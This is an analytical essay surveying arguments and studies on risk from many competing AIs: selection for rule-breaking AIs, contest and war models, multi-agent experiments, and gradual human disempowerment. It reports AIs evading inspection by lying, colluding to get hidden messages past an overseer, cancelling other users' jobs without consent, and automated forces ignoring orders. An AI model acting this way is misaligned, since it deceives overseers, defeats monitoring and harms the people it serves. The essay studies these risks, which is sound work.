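Hendrycks compares AIs told never to break the law with AIs told not to get caught. AIs of the second kind have more options, so he expects them to do better. Suppose each kind starts as half the population, and in each generation the rule-breakers leave 1.1 copies for every one that the law-abiding AIs leave. If copying is exact, the rule-breakers' share rises to 52 per cent after one generation, 72 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after fifty. Fifty generations would take about two days if AIs redesigned themselves every hour.

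Now suppose that in each generation developers find a tenth of the new rule-breakers and retrain them to obey the law. The rule-breakers' share then falls to 47 per cent after one generation and keeps falling. Modest but regular correction can therefore outweigh a 10 per cent advantage. Animals have no equivalent, because nobody inspects and retrains their young. But inspection may miss the best liars, who would then have the whole advantage to themselves. Hendrycks notes that appearing useful can help an AI spread, as can being useful.

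AIs clearly differ in how fast they spread, but the other two conditions, variation and inheritance, are less certain than he suggests. A million copies of one model may have different instructions but the same underlying values, which leaves few differences for selection to act on. He argues that inheritance holds even when a company trains a new model from scratch, because the company reuses designs, data and training environments. This shows that some traits pass on, but a tendency to cheat customers passes on only if something in the reused material teaches it.

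Which values survive also depends on who does the selecting. As long as people choose which AIs to copy, an AI that visibly harms its users will lose them, as Internet Explorer did. But customers have much less reason to reject an AI that harms somebody else for their benefit. Once AIs design and choose their own successors, human preferences may count for little. Selection would affect values less if the AIs looked far enough ahead to compete hard now and act on their other values later, as the strategy-stealing assumption supposes.

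### Whether competition also creates values

In his December 2025 talk, Millidge argued that Alexander's picture of competition doesn't fit nature. Plankton live in Malthusian conditions, in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that energy spent on growing fast isn't available for defence, so species specialise. Another is that each new species creates opportunities for others that eat it, hide from it or live on its waste. A third is that the more common a species becomes, the more its competitors gain from countering it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

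The standard hawk-dove model shows how competition can sustain two strategies. Animals compete for food worth 4. Two doves share it and get 2 each. A hawk takes all 4 from a dove, but when two hawks meet they fight, and the loser suffers an injury worth −10, so each averages −3. Hawks do better than doves when they are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at 40 per cent hawks, where both kinds average 1.2.

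This is a good answer to the fear that competition makes everything identical. It doesn't answer Bostrom's worry about an uninhabited society, because such a society could contain millions of kinds of machine without any of them being conscious. Plankton, for example, are diverse but presumably not conscious.

Millidge's stronger argument is that competition produced human emotions and values. Friendship and affection help animals that do better together, curiosity and play help them learn, and anger leads them to punish cheats. He even defends envy, because it makes a group resist any member who becomes too powerful. Human cultures then turned these drives into ideals such as justice and honour, which AIs learn from human writing. He also disagrees with Alexander about spare resources, which he thinks mostly lead to random drift.

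Even if competition produced kindness once, it may not do so reliably. Bostrom's paper warns against generalising from our own history. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before intelligence evolved, intelligent beings on the remaining planets would still look back on a history of progress, as we do. One of Millidge's commenters also thought that evolution could have given a clever, tool-using animal social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

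### Would AIs meet the conditions for cooperation?

Millidge thinks cooperation arises only among agents of roughly equal power who can gain from trade, communicate well, remember who cheated and deter cheating. He adds that agents adopt cooperation as a value only if their computing power is limited.

Reputation matters because an agent that cheats can lose the benefits of later cooperation. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and its victim gets nothing. If they meet only once, each does better by cheating. Now suppose each meeting has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, and that once either agent cheats, both cheat in every later meeting. An agent can then expect a total of 30 points from cooperating throughout and 14 from cheating at the start. If the chance of another meeting is only 20 per cent, it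 can expect 3.75 from cooperating and 5.25 from cheating.

AIs could meet this condition better than people do. They may live indefinitely, remember every deal and inspect one another's code, and they should find it easier to communicate. An AI that cheats might still escape its record by making a copy of itself under a new name, unless others refused to deal with strangers.

Gains from trade are less certain between AIs. People want many different things, so they can nearly always find something to exchange. AIs that each have a single goal, such as making paperclips or staples, have much less to offer each other. Power may also become unequal if some AIs improve much faster than others or merge.

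AIs seem most likely to outgrow the condition about computing power. Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts that people follow because they can't work out, case by case, when a theft would go unpunished. A sufficiently capable AI might do that calculation every time. It would then cooperate whenever cooperation benefited it, perhaps always, without having anything a moral philosopher would call a value. And if AIs could read one another's minds so well that none could cheat, they would have little use for honesty as a virtue. There is therefore more reason to expect AIs to cooperate than to expect them to be kind.

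A commenter on the talk made a related objection. Evolution made people want friendship for its own sake, and such wants are hard to remove. A habit someone adopts for its usefulness is much more fragile. As a child, the commenter learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped almost as soon as asking was no longer useful. An AI that had only learned that friendship is useful could drop its friends as easily. Millidge mostly agreed, and said that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always.

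### Cooperation with the weak

Even real friendship among AIs might leave people out. In the example of repeated meetings, the cheat loses because its victim can stop cooperating. If the victim can neither retaliate nor leave, the cheat can go on taking 5 every time. Another commenter pointed out that human goodness developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is "not encouraging". Millidge accepts that cooperation among AIs needn't include humans. He tentatively suggests making as many AIs as possible care about people from the start, and connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part on more equal terms.

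Hanson is more hopeful about the weak because he thinks potential attackers, much like Bostrom's hundred conspirators, might hesitate for fear of becoming the next victims. He wrote in 1994 that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, everyone with blond hair might be killed next week. This fear protects a group better when its members have friends and business partners among the potential attackers, so he recommended letting uploads live and work among humans and warned against treating them as property.

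Fear of setting a precedent protects the weak only if the strong can imagine being next. Uploads would remember being human, and Hanson expects those that retire to be vulnerable in much the same way as humans are. AIs that had never been human might see a clear line between themselves and people. Humans have drawn a similar line between themselves and animals, clearing forests to build houses without worrying that this makes their own property less secure.

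## How rivalry among AIs could waste resources or lead to war

AIs too evenly matched for any to dominate can still make one another poorer through negative-sum competition, which is rivalry that leaves every participant worse off than an agreement they could have made. For example, two companies that each spend a fortune on lawyers to win the same patent would both expect to do better by sharing it and avoiding the legal fees.

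### What a contest costs

In the standard economic model of a contest, rivals compete for a prize worth 100. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of all the spending, and nobody gets the money back. A rival that spends x when total spending is S can expect to gain 100x/S − x. Spending one more unit pays as long as 100(S − x)/S² is greater than 1. If there are n equal rivals, each spends S/n, and total spending settles at

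100(n − 1)/n.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain | Each would gain by sharing the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

Economists call it "rent dissipation" when rivals use up the value of a prize by competing for it, and they have studied it with formal models since 1980. Dickson et al. include lawsuits and violent conflict among the contests these models describe.

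Seeing the waste isn't enough for rivals to stop it, because each can gain by breaking an agreement to spend less. Suppose two of them agree to spend only 1 each, so each expects to gain 49. If one keeps the agreement, the other can spend 9, win nine times out of ten and expect to gain 81.

The waste grows when small differences in spending have more effect on who wins. If the chance of winning depends on the square of what each rival spends, two rivals use up the whole prize. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives a reason to expect AI to sharpen competition in this way, which is that AI tools could always find shoppers the cheapest product. Companies have some room to treat their workers well because shoppers don't compare every price, and these tools could remove it.

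Rivals waste less when they are unevenly matched. If one of two rivals must spend four times as much as the other for the same effect, their total spending falls by 36%. So the balance of power that keeps any one AI from ruling also makes contests among AIs more wasteful.

How much the world loses from rivalry depends on how the rivals compete. Spending on missiles or lawsuits may benefit nobody but the rivals, while price cuts leave customers with more money. An agreement to stop competing can therefore help the rivals and hurt everyone else. AI Impacts knows of no past case of this kind of competition threatening humanity's existence.

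### A race through space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models an extreme case, a race for stars that nobody owns. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and then spend them on launching "seeds" towards other oases. A colony that stays longer can launch more seeds, but it falls further behind the colonization front.

Suppose that each colony at the front leaves two surviving daughter colonies on average. Some colonists could leave a little earlier, accept slightly fewer survivors and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until each colony at the front leaves only one survivor on average, since colonists who hurried any more would die out. In symbols, the colonists at the front have the highest x/T for which

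N/A ≥ 1,

where x is the distance from one colony to the next, T is the time between them, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. If only one seed in a trillion survives the trip, each colony launches a trillion. Nearly everything it gathers is lost between the stars.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and move on. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. The race selects for colonists who behave like power maximizers, even if none started out that way.

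This result requires that the colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony is free to act on its own values, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to work. Most importantly, it requires that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first gets them. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. If settlers could enforce an early agreement about who gets which stars, they would have much less reason to hurry.

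*Space races* questions whether selection would have enough time to change what colonists want, because if ships fly very long distances, there are few generations of colonies between the starting point and the edge. Wei Dai also suggested that only regions on a border would need to race, and that the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that he doubted they would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to know.

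The first wave of colonists may also leave many resources for others. Hanson suggests that collecting most of a star's light might take too long to interest colonists at the front. He acknowledges that slower waves of settlers with different preferences could follow, but he left them out of most of his analysis. A wave moving at 79 per cent of the front's speed would reach about half as much space. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that what our descendants will be like depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

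### Why rational agents fight

An arms race is a contest for safety or control. One side arms to protect itself, which makes the other side less safe, so the other arms too. But Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this doesn't explain why anyone would fight. War destroys things, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. In the earlier example, two AIs share 100 units of resources, A would win a war with 60 per cent probability, and the war would destroy 20 units. Both prefer a 60/40 split to fighting.

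Two AIs that would otherwise keep the peace may prefer war if staying armed uses up enough resources. Suppose they must use 30 of their 100 units on weapons to deter each other permanently. Peace then leaves 70 units, and a 60/40 split gives A 42 and B 28. War would give them 48 and 32 on average, so both would rather fight. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes this as a distinct cause of war. Disarming would be better still for both AIs, but only if each could be sure that the other had disarmed.

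#### Private information

Fearon's other explanations begin with what each side knows about itself. Suppose B doesn't know whether A's chance of winning is 40 or 80 per cent, and thinks the two equally likely. A weak A would accept 32 units, and a strong A would insist on 64. If B offers 64, it avoids war and keeps 36. If B offers 32, it keeps 68 when A is weak, but when A is strong, A rejects the offer and B can expect 16 from the war, for an average of 42. B therefore does better on average by offering 32, even though this creates a 50 per cent chance of war.

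A can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would say the same to get a better deal. B would be more careful if war were more destructive. If fighting destroyed 40 units, for example, B would do better to offer the 48 that a strong A would then demand.

#### Promises and shifts in power

Two AIs that know everything about each other may still fight if they can't trust each other's promises, for example when one, B, expects the other, A, to grow stronger. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 100, a war would destroy a fifth of them, and A's chance of winning is p now and q next year. B can expect 80(1 − p) from attacking now. If it waits, it can expect at most 100 − 80q, because A could expect 80q from fighting next year. B therefore does better by attacking now if A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the same rise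 took decades, B could enjoy its share in the meantime and would lose less by waiting.

An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. Suppose two equal AIs would each have a 70 per cent chance of winning if they attacked first. Each would then expect 56 units from striking first, compared with 50 from an even split. A war that either might start is worth only 40 units to each on average, so both prefer the split, but neither can rely on the other to wait.

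A concession can also shift power. An AI that hands over a chip factory to keep the peace gives its rival the means to demand more. Powell's historical examples include Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. He shows that all these failures of commitment share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

He also gives evidence that private information isn't enough to explain long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do.

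Rapid progress in AI could produce the kind of shift that Powell describes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to governments and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. Such a war is far from certain. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it didn't attack the Soviet Union, although it could expect to lose that advantage.

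### Whether AIs could make better agreements

AIs might avoid these failures more easily than governments do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that one AI could in principle read another's code or run a copy of it to see how it would behave. An AI could also inspect a rival's secrets and then forget them, like Shulman's inspectors. In the example above, a strong A could prove its strength without helping B prepare a defence. B would then offer 64 units, and there would be no war.

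These methods are still mostly theoretical. Hammond and colleagues add that bargaining often fails because agents have reasons to hide information, so more intelligence won't necessarily help. Better information can even lead to war. In Powell's account, Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 as it became more certain that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy Hitler. Similarly, an AI might attack sooner if it inspected a rival and found that it was a power maximizer, because lasting agreements with power maximizers fail.

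Tools that make promises believable do the same for threats. Ransomware pays better if the victim trusts the hacker to restore the data after payment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were killed. A commitment that nobody can cancel is a good deterrent, but it would be carried out even after a false alarm. AIs might also hurry to commit themselves before their rivals do. If two AIs each bind themselves to fight unless they get at least 60 of the 100 units, before learning what the other has done, war is certain.

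AIs that can avoid wasteful contests by reaching agreements may also use those agreements against people. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AIs collusion. Their best example is German petrol stations, which began widely using adaptive pricing software in 2017. In areas with two competitors, adopting the software raised profit margins by 28 per cent, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other, at customers' expense.

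Collusion could also defeat safety measures that rely on one AI to watch another. In an experiment the report describes, GPT-4, which is now outdated, got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time. Better tools for cooperation probably make war between AIs less likely, but people will share the benefit only if they are parties to the agreements or can police them.

### What groups of AI agents do now

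Hammond and colleagues distinguish collusion, which is unwanted cooperation, from two ways that desirable cooperation can fail. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make failures more likely, including private information, selection pressures and networks that spread one agent's mistakes to others.

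*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents whose users wanted different things from a shared resource. The 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. Each scenario compared one agent that served every user with a team of separate agents, one per user, that could send messages. The table gives average results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

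| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For group orders and bookings, one agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

Many of these agents did too little, whereas the contest model predicts that agents will do too much to win. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did so. Runs with this interference usually had better results for the group, though the users whose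 jobs were cancelled might not have considered them better.

Much of the damage came from poor procedure. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had the message in view only about half to two thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the rule. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. Separate agents can therefore do better than one, at least when somebody can give them all the same good rules.

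#### Teams with one goal

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed the conflict between users. They asked either a single AI agent or a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

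The team's software caught far fewer cases when the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scoring 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

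Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the safety of the whole to others. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one programmer the authority to fix anything unsafe.

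Agents can also fail because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete eight of their requests. The groups left more capacity unused when all nine agents received the same random number than when each received a different one, presumably because the same input led too many of them to choose the same service. Copies of one model may need a way to act differently from one another, even if they share a goal.

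### From a few agents to an economy

These experiments show that agents that perform well alone can perform badly together, so tests of a single agent are a poor guide to what a group will do. Because the researchers changed one rule at a time, the experiments are also fairly good evidence of which rules help. They are much weaker evidence of how often such failures would happen in an economy, because the researchers chose tasks in which goals or users were bound to clash, and most groups consisted of copies of one model.

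The experiments also lack most of the features that make economic competition work or fail. The agents couldn't buy a larger share of the computing budget, sue an agent that cancelled their jobs, or refuse to deal with it the next month. They also couldn't save their winnings and grow, so the experiments tested neither arms races nor selection over many generations. Prices and courts might prevent many of the failures, but larger stakes might give agents reasons to fight that they don't have in a booking system. Hammond and colleagues warn that it is hard to build test environments realistic enough for the lessons to apply elsewhere. Larger tests also take a lot of computation. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

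Real markets offer evidence on a larger scale, though mostly from much simpler programs. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that high-speed trading programs hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. Testing any one of those programs alone would probably not have revealed the danger. A brief trading halt helped end the crash, and that halt was possible only because an exchange could stop all its traders at once.

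## How humans could lose influence without any AI taking over

Rivalry among AIs might stop any one of them from ruling the world, but it wouldn't give people a say in what happens, just as disagreements among humans have done little to help chimpanzees. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that what matters is "whether humans have been left out", by one AI or by many. He thinks people would be in a weak position if nearly all the most capable AIs sought power in ways nobody intended and also drove most scientific and economic growth.

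People would probably give AIs a place in the economy even if those AIs would seize power given the chance. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and win elections for their clients, who work well for rewards but would take over if they could. In a pandemic, somebody would use them anyway, and competitors who refused would fall behind. Christiano said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that people couldn't undo the change once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", because almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that didn't want to go back.

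### Pursuing what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could lose influence even if no AI set out to gain power. He starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A developer can train an AI to win votes by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but she can't train it this way to help voters decide which candidate would make society better, because she can't measure whether they decided well.

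Suppose a city gives an AI $1 million to reduce reported burglaries. It costs $1,000 to prevent a burglary and $10 to make the report form tedious enough that one more victim gives up. The money could prevent 1,000 burglaries or keep up to 100,000 from being reported, so an AI whose only goal is to lower the reported number will make the form more tedious.

People could still intervene at this stage, and Christiano expects them to for a while. The city could survey its residents about burglaries they hadn't reported, or forbid changes to the form. But he expects that as the world gets more complicated, people will need AIs to find the faults in their measures, and they would have to judge those AIs by some other measure. A large reform would also face opposition from millions of AIs pursuing the old targets, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

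People might not agree that anything was wrong. They would be getting richer for a time, and Christiano thinks informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether the AIs' long-term aims were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Investors who wanted to use their profits to change the world might end up with advisers who only convinced them they had changed it.

Christiano's story assumes that cheating gets easier faster than checking does. An AI that can think of the tedious form can also warn an auditor about it, so people might keep up if they had auditors they could trust.

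In the second half of his essay, some AIs want influence and behave well because that is the best way to get it. Eventually people depend on so many of them that a war or natural disaster could set off failures that nobody could recover from. Or military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. A commenter worried that readers would picture these futures without robot armies, when any attempt by people to take back control would fail partly because AIs commanded most of the world's military force. A gradual loss of influence could therefore end in something very like a takeover.

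### Companies that trade with one another

Competition between companies could also push people out. Critch (2021) illustrates this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with a story about a "production web":

1. Software companies sell an AI that can do managers' jobs. Businesses that use it make faster and better deals, and the others fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. Robot factories that can build almost anything join them, and soon the group needs nothing from outside.
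3. The companies replace their human workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people a wealth of cheap goods. They find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they used to audit.
4. Once the companies no longer need people's goodwill, less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

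Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating instead of losing the companies' business, but it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Correcting one AI or closing one company would therefore not be enough, so he also wants agreements that reduce the pressure to compete.

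The best time to intervene is while the companies still need customers and regulators can still demand records. In one scenario, regulators do demand them, but some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. By the time people want to shut the companies down, their governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Competition law doesn't help either, because it depends on showing harm to consumers, and prices are very low.

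Critch himself cites research showing that competition between countries has sometimes raised safety standards instead of weakening them. Regulators in a large market could refuse goods from any company that wouldn't let them inspect its accounts, but this threat would work only while the companies needed human customers.

### When institutions no longer depend on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture and the state as well as the economy. They argue that people influence all three deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and also because none of these systems has ever worked without human labour and thought. This second kind of influence may be more important, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it.

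American workers have received about 60 per cent of the country's output for over a century, and household spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. People therefore do most of the work and decide what most of it is for. If AIs did the work, people would lose their wages and, unless they had some other income, most of their power as customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AIs will soon have, which would speed up the change.

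Ideas have needed people to keep them alive, which has limited how harmful they can become, because a movement that ruined its followers would eventually run out of them. AIs could keep such an idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Stories about Sydney went into the training data of later models, and a short prompt could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

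Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and carry out orders, and people can refuse. A government that got its money from AI companies and its police from AI developers would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. It could also stop many protests before they started.

The time to intervene is while wages are falling but votes still influence the government. Voters could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who used to fund the state would then depend on it, while the state would have less reason to listen to them. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what voters hear. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to prevent reform.

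People might lose only relative influence, becoming richer while directing a shrinking share of the world's resources. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. In the worse case, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford to live.

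Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account every reaction makes matters worse. He thinks a society that saw itself heading towards catastrophe would fight over it, and that this would change the outcome. The expectation of powerful AI might even cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank by making its customers withdraw their money.

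A simple model shows why the strength of resistance matters. Suppose the economy, culture and the state have each drifted equally far from what people want. Each year, people correct 30 per cent of the drift in each system, but each system adds 10 per cent of its drift to each of the other two. The drift then shrinks by 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 per cent a year. If each system instead adds 20 per cent to each of the other two, the drift grows by 10 per cent a year.

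Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that AI would weaken correction and strengthen the harmful links. Jedlička makes a good case for expecting more resistance than they describe, but he uses history mainly as illustration and doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be. Nobody yet knows which effect would be larger.

### Whether owning the machines would protect people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson doubts that people would lose their economic power along with their wages. If AIs earn nothing, he argues, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition between copies of an AI may push those wages down to running costs, and governments can tax the rest. He expects extreme inequality because most people own little capital, but he thinks the winners would be human.

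Millidge had argued the opposite in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), using the example of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

In Millidge's account, the aristocrats owned farmland, while most growth was in factories, railways and other new businesses that other people owned. The aristocrats also understood farming much better than industry. A landlord who knew what a field would produce could charge a farmer nearly all the surplus as rent. He couldn't tell what a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory's owner kept much of the profit. Millidge expects AIs to gain from human investors' ignorance in the same way. He argues that even if only 1 per cent of new wealth went to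 AIs, the human share would keep shrinking.

However, the share of returns that AIs keep matters a great deal. Suppose people start with all the world's capital, AIs keep a fixed share of the return on whatever people still own, and everyone reinvests all they earn.

| Part of the return on human capital that AIs keep | Human share after the economy doubles 10 times | Human share after it doubles 44 times |
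|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 80% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.0003% |

After the economy had doubled 44 times, enough to take energy use to about the Sun's whole output, people would still own most of it if existing owners failed to capture 1 per cent of the new value from each doubling, but almost none of it if they failed to capture 50 per cent. Millidge thinks that existing owners capture less than half of new value today.

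But much of that value goes to other people, who can own companies, while AIs might not be allowed to. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to allow AI ownership, because an owner can have an AI make every business decision and still keep the profits. In that case, individual people would gain and lose wealth, but the human share of ownership would stay at 100 per cent.

AIs could still gain control without owning anything. Millidge points out that investors already know too little about most companies to overrule their managers, and AI managers who thought faster and understood more would be even harder to overrule. He doesn't expect people to be poor, and thinks nearly everyone might live far better than today. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* thought a peaceful loss of human power might not be bad, if AIs deserve to inherit the future as children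 do.

### Whether the law would protect owners

Property law might survive because AIs that trade with one another also need a way to record who owns what and to enforce contracts. Hanson suggests they might respect human claims for fear that seizing human property would set a precedent. Even without that fear, they might leave the rules alone because so much of their business already relies on them.

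*Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes strengthening this shared interest by letting AIs own their labour, which would give them more to gain from trade and less reason for conflict. The policy would cost people little if the AIs were aligned, because they could give their income back, but it would create the leak that Millidge describes if they weren't.

The case against relying on the law is that these owners would have no other protection. They couldn't strike, because nobody would need their work, or fight, because machines would make up the police and the armed forces. They also might not understand the rules well enough to notice that they were losing.

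AIs could dispossess human shareholders without breaking property law, by using it or changing it. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the British Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned common land into private property. Landowners dominated Parliament, while most of the villagers who had grazed animals on the commons couldn't vote. Many villagers lost their livelihoods even though property law remained as strong as ever. Shareholders who couldn't follow what their legislature was doing might lose their dividends in the same way, through new taxes, licences or obscure legal clauses.

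Losing property would also be harder to recover from. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but someone who lived on dividends in an economy without wages would have no way to earn back what she lost.

### What oil states suggest

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a machine economy to a state that lives on oil. A government funded by oil has less need to educate its citizens or keep them content, and some oil-rich states have done less for ordinary people than their neighbours have. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies will have even less reason to invest in people once AI does the work. Laine argued earlier, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that AI would also make those who already have power more effective and harder to remove.

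Most studies of oil states find that resource wealth harms politics, but some credible ones find no effect, or harm only in certain times and places. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, uses a formal model to explain part of the difference. In the model, leaders who faced few limits before the money arrived have little reason to accept them afterwards. Norway, by contrast, was a long-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one.

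This suggests that voters should decide how to share the income from AI before it becomes the state's main source of money. But Norway is an incomplete test, because its government still needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals, offices and army. A government that could replace all of those workers with AI might find it easier to ignore the limits it had inherited.

### Whether loyal AIs would let it happen

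All these accounts are less plausible if people have capable AIs that faithfully represent them. Davidson points out that only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. They could ask truthful AIs whether they were about to lose power, and because there are so few of them, they should be able to agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

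Christiano raised a similar objection to the production web. An AI that ran a company for its shareholders would automate and grow as fast as any other AI, but it would use the proceeds for their benefit. It would warn the board if the company was heading for disaster, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

Critch replied that the board might have told the AI to stop asking. In his scenario, the AI at first consults the board about important decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them, even though the AI warns that it will then serve the board less well. Every board would like all companies to slow down, but none wants to do so alone, and competition law may prevent them from agreeing to do it together. The boards therefore lose control even though the AIs follow their instructions.

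Critch's reply plausibly explains how people could lose track of what their companies were doing, but it explains less convincingly how they could lose breathable air. An AI that can run a company without supervision should be able to work out that its shareholders want to stay alive. The remaining danger is that protecting them would slow the company's growth too much. Christiano thinks the slowdown would be slight, in which case people could keep up the protection for a very long time. Critch thinks that companies that didn't protect people would gain a larger advantage in the first years of automation.

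Kulveit replied to Davidson that AIs would be loyal to institutions, not to the people nominally in charge. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government uses it. A ministry's AIs might serve the ministry in the same way, while the minister signed whatever they produced. If they obeyed the country's leader personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship. Another commenter objected that the way British kings lost power looks more like a takeover than a gradual decline, since their opponents beheaded Charles I and drove out James II.

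Kulveit also doubted that wealth would let people control culture, because anonymous social media accounts run by people with hardly any money already influence billionaires. A co-author added that a leader might knowingly make a bad bargain, accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI act freely afterwards. Rivals might then have to make similar bargains to keep up.

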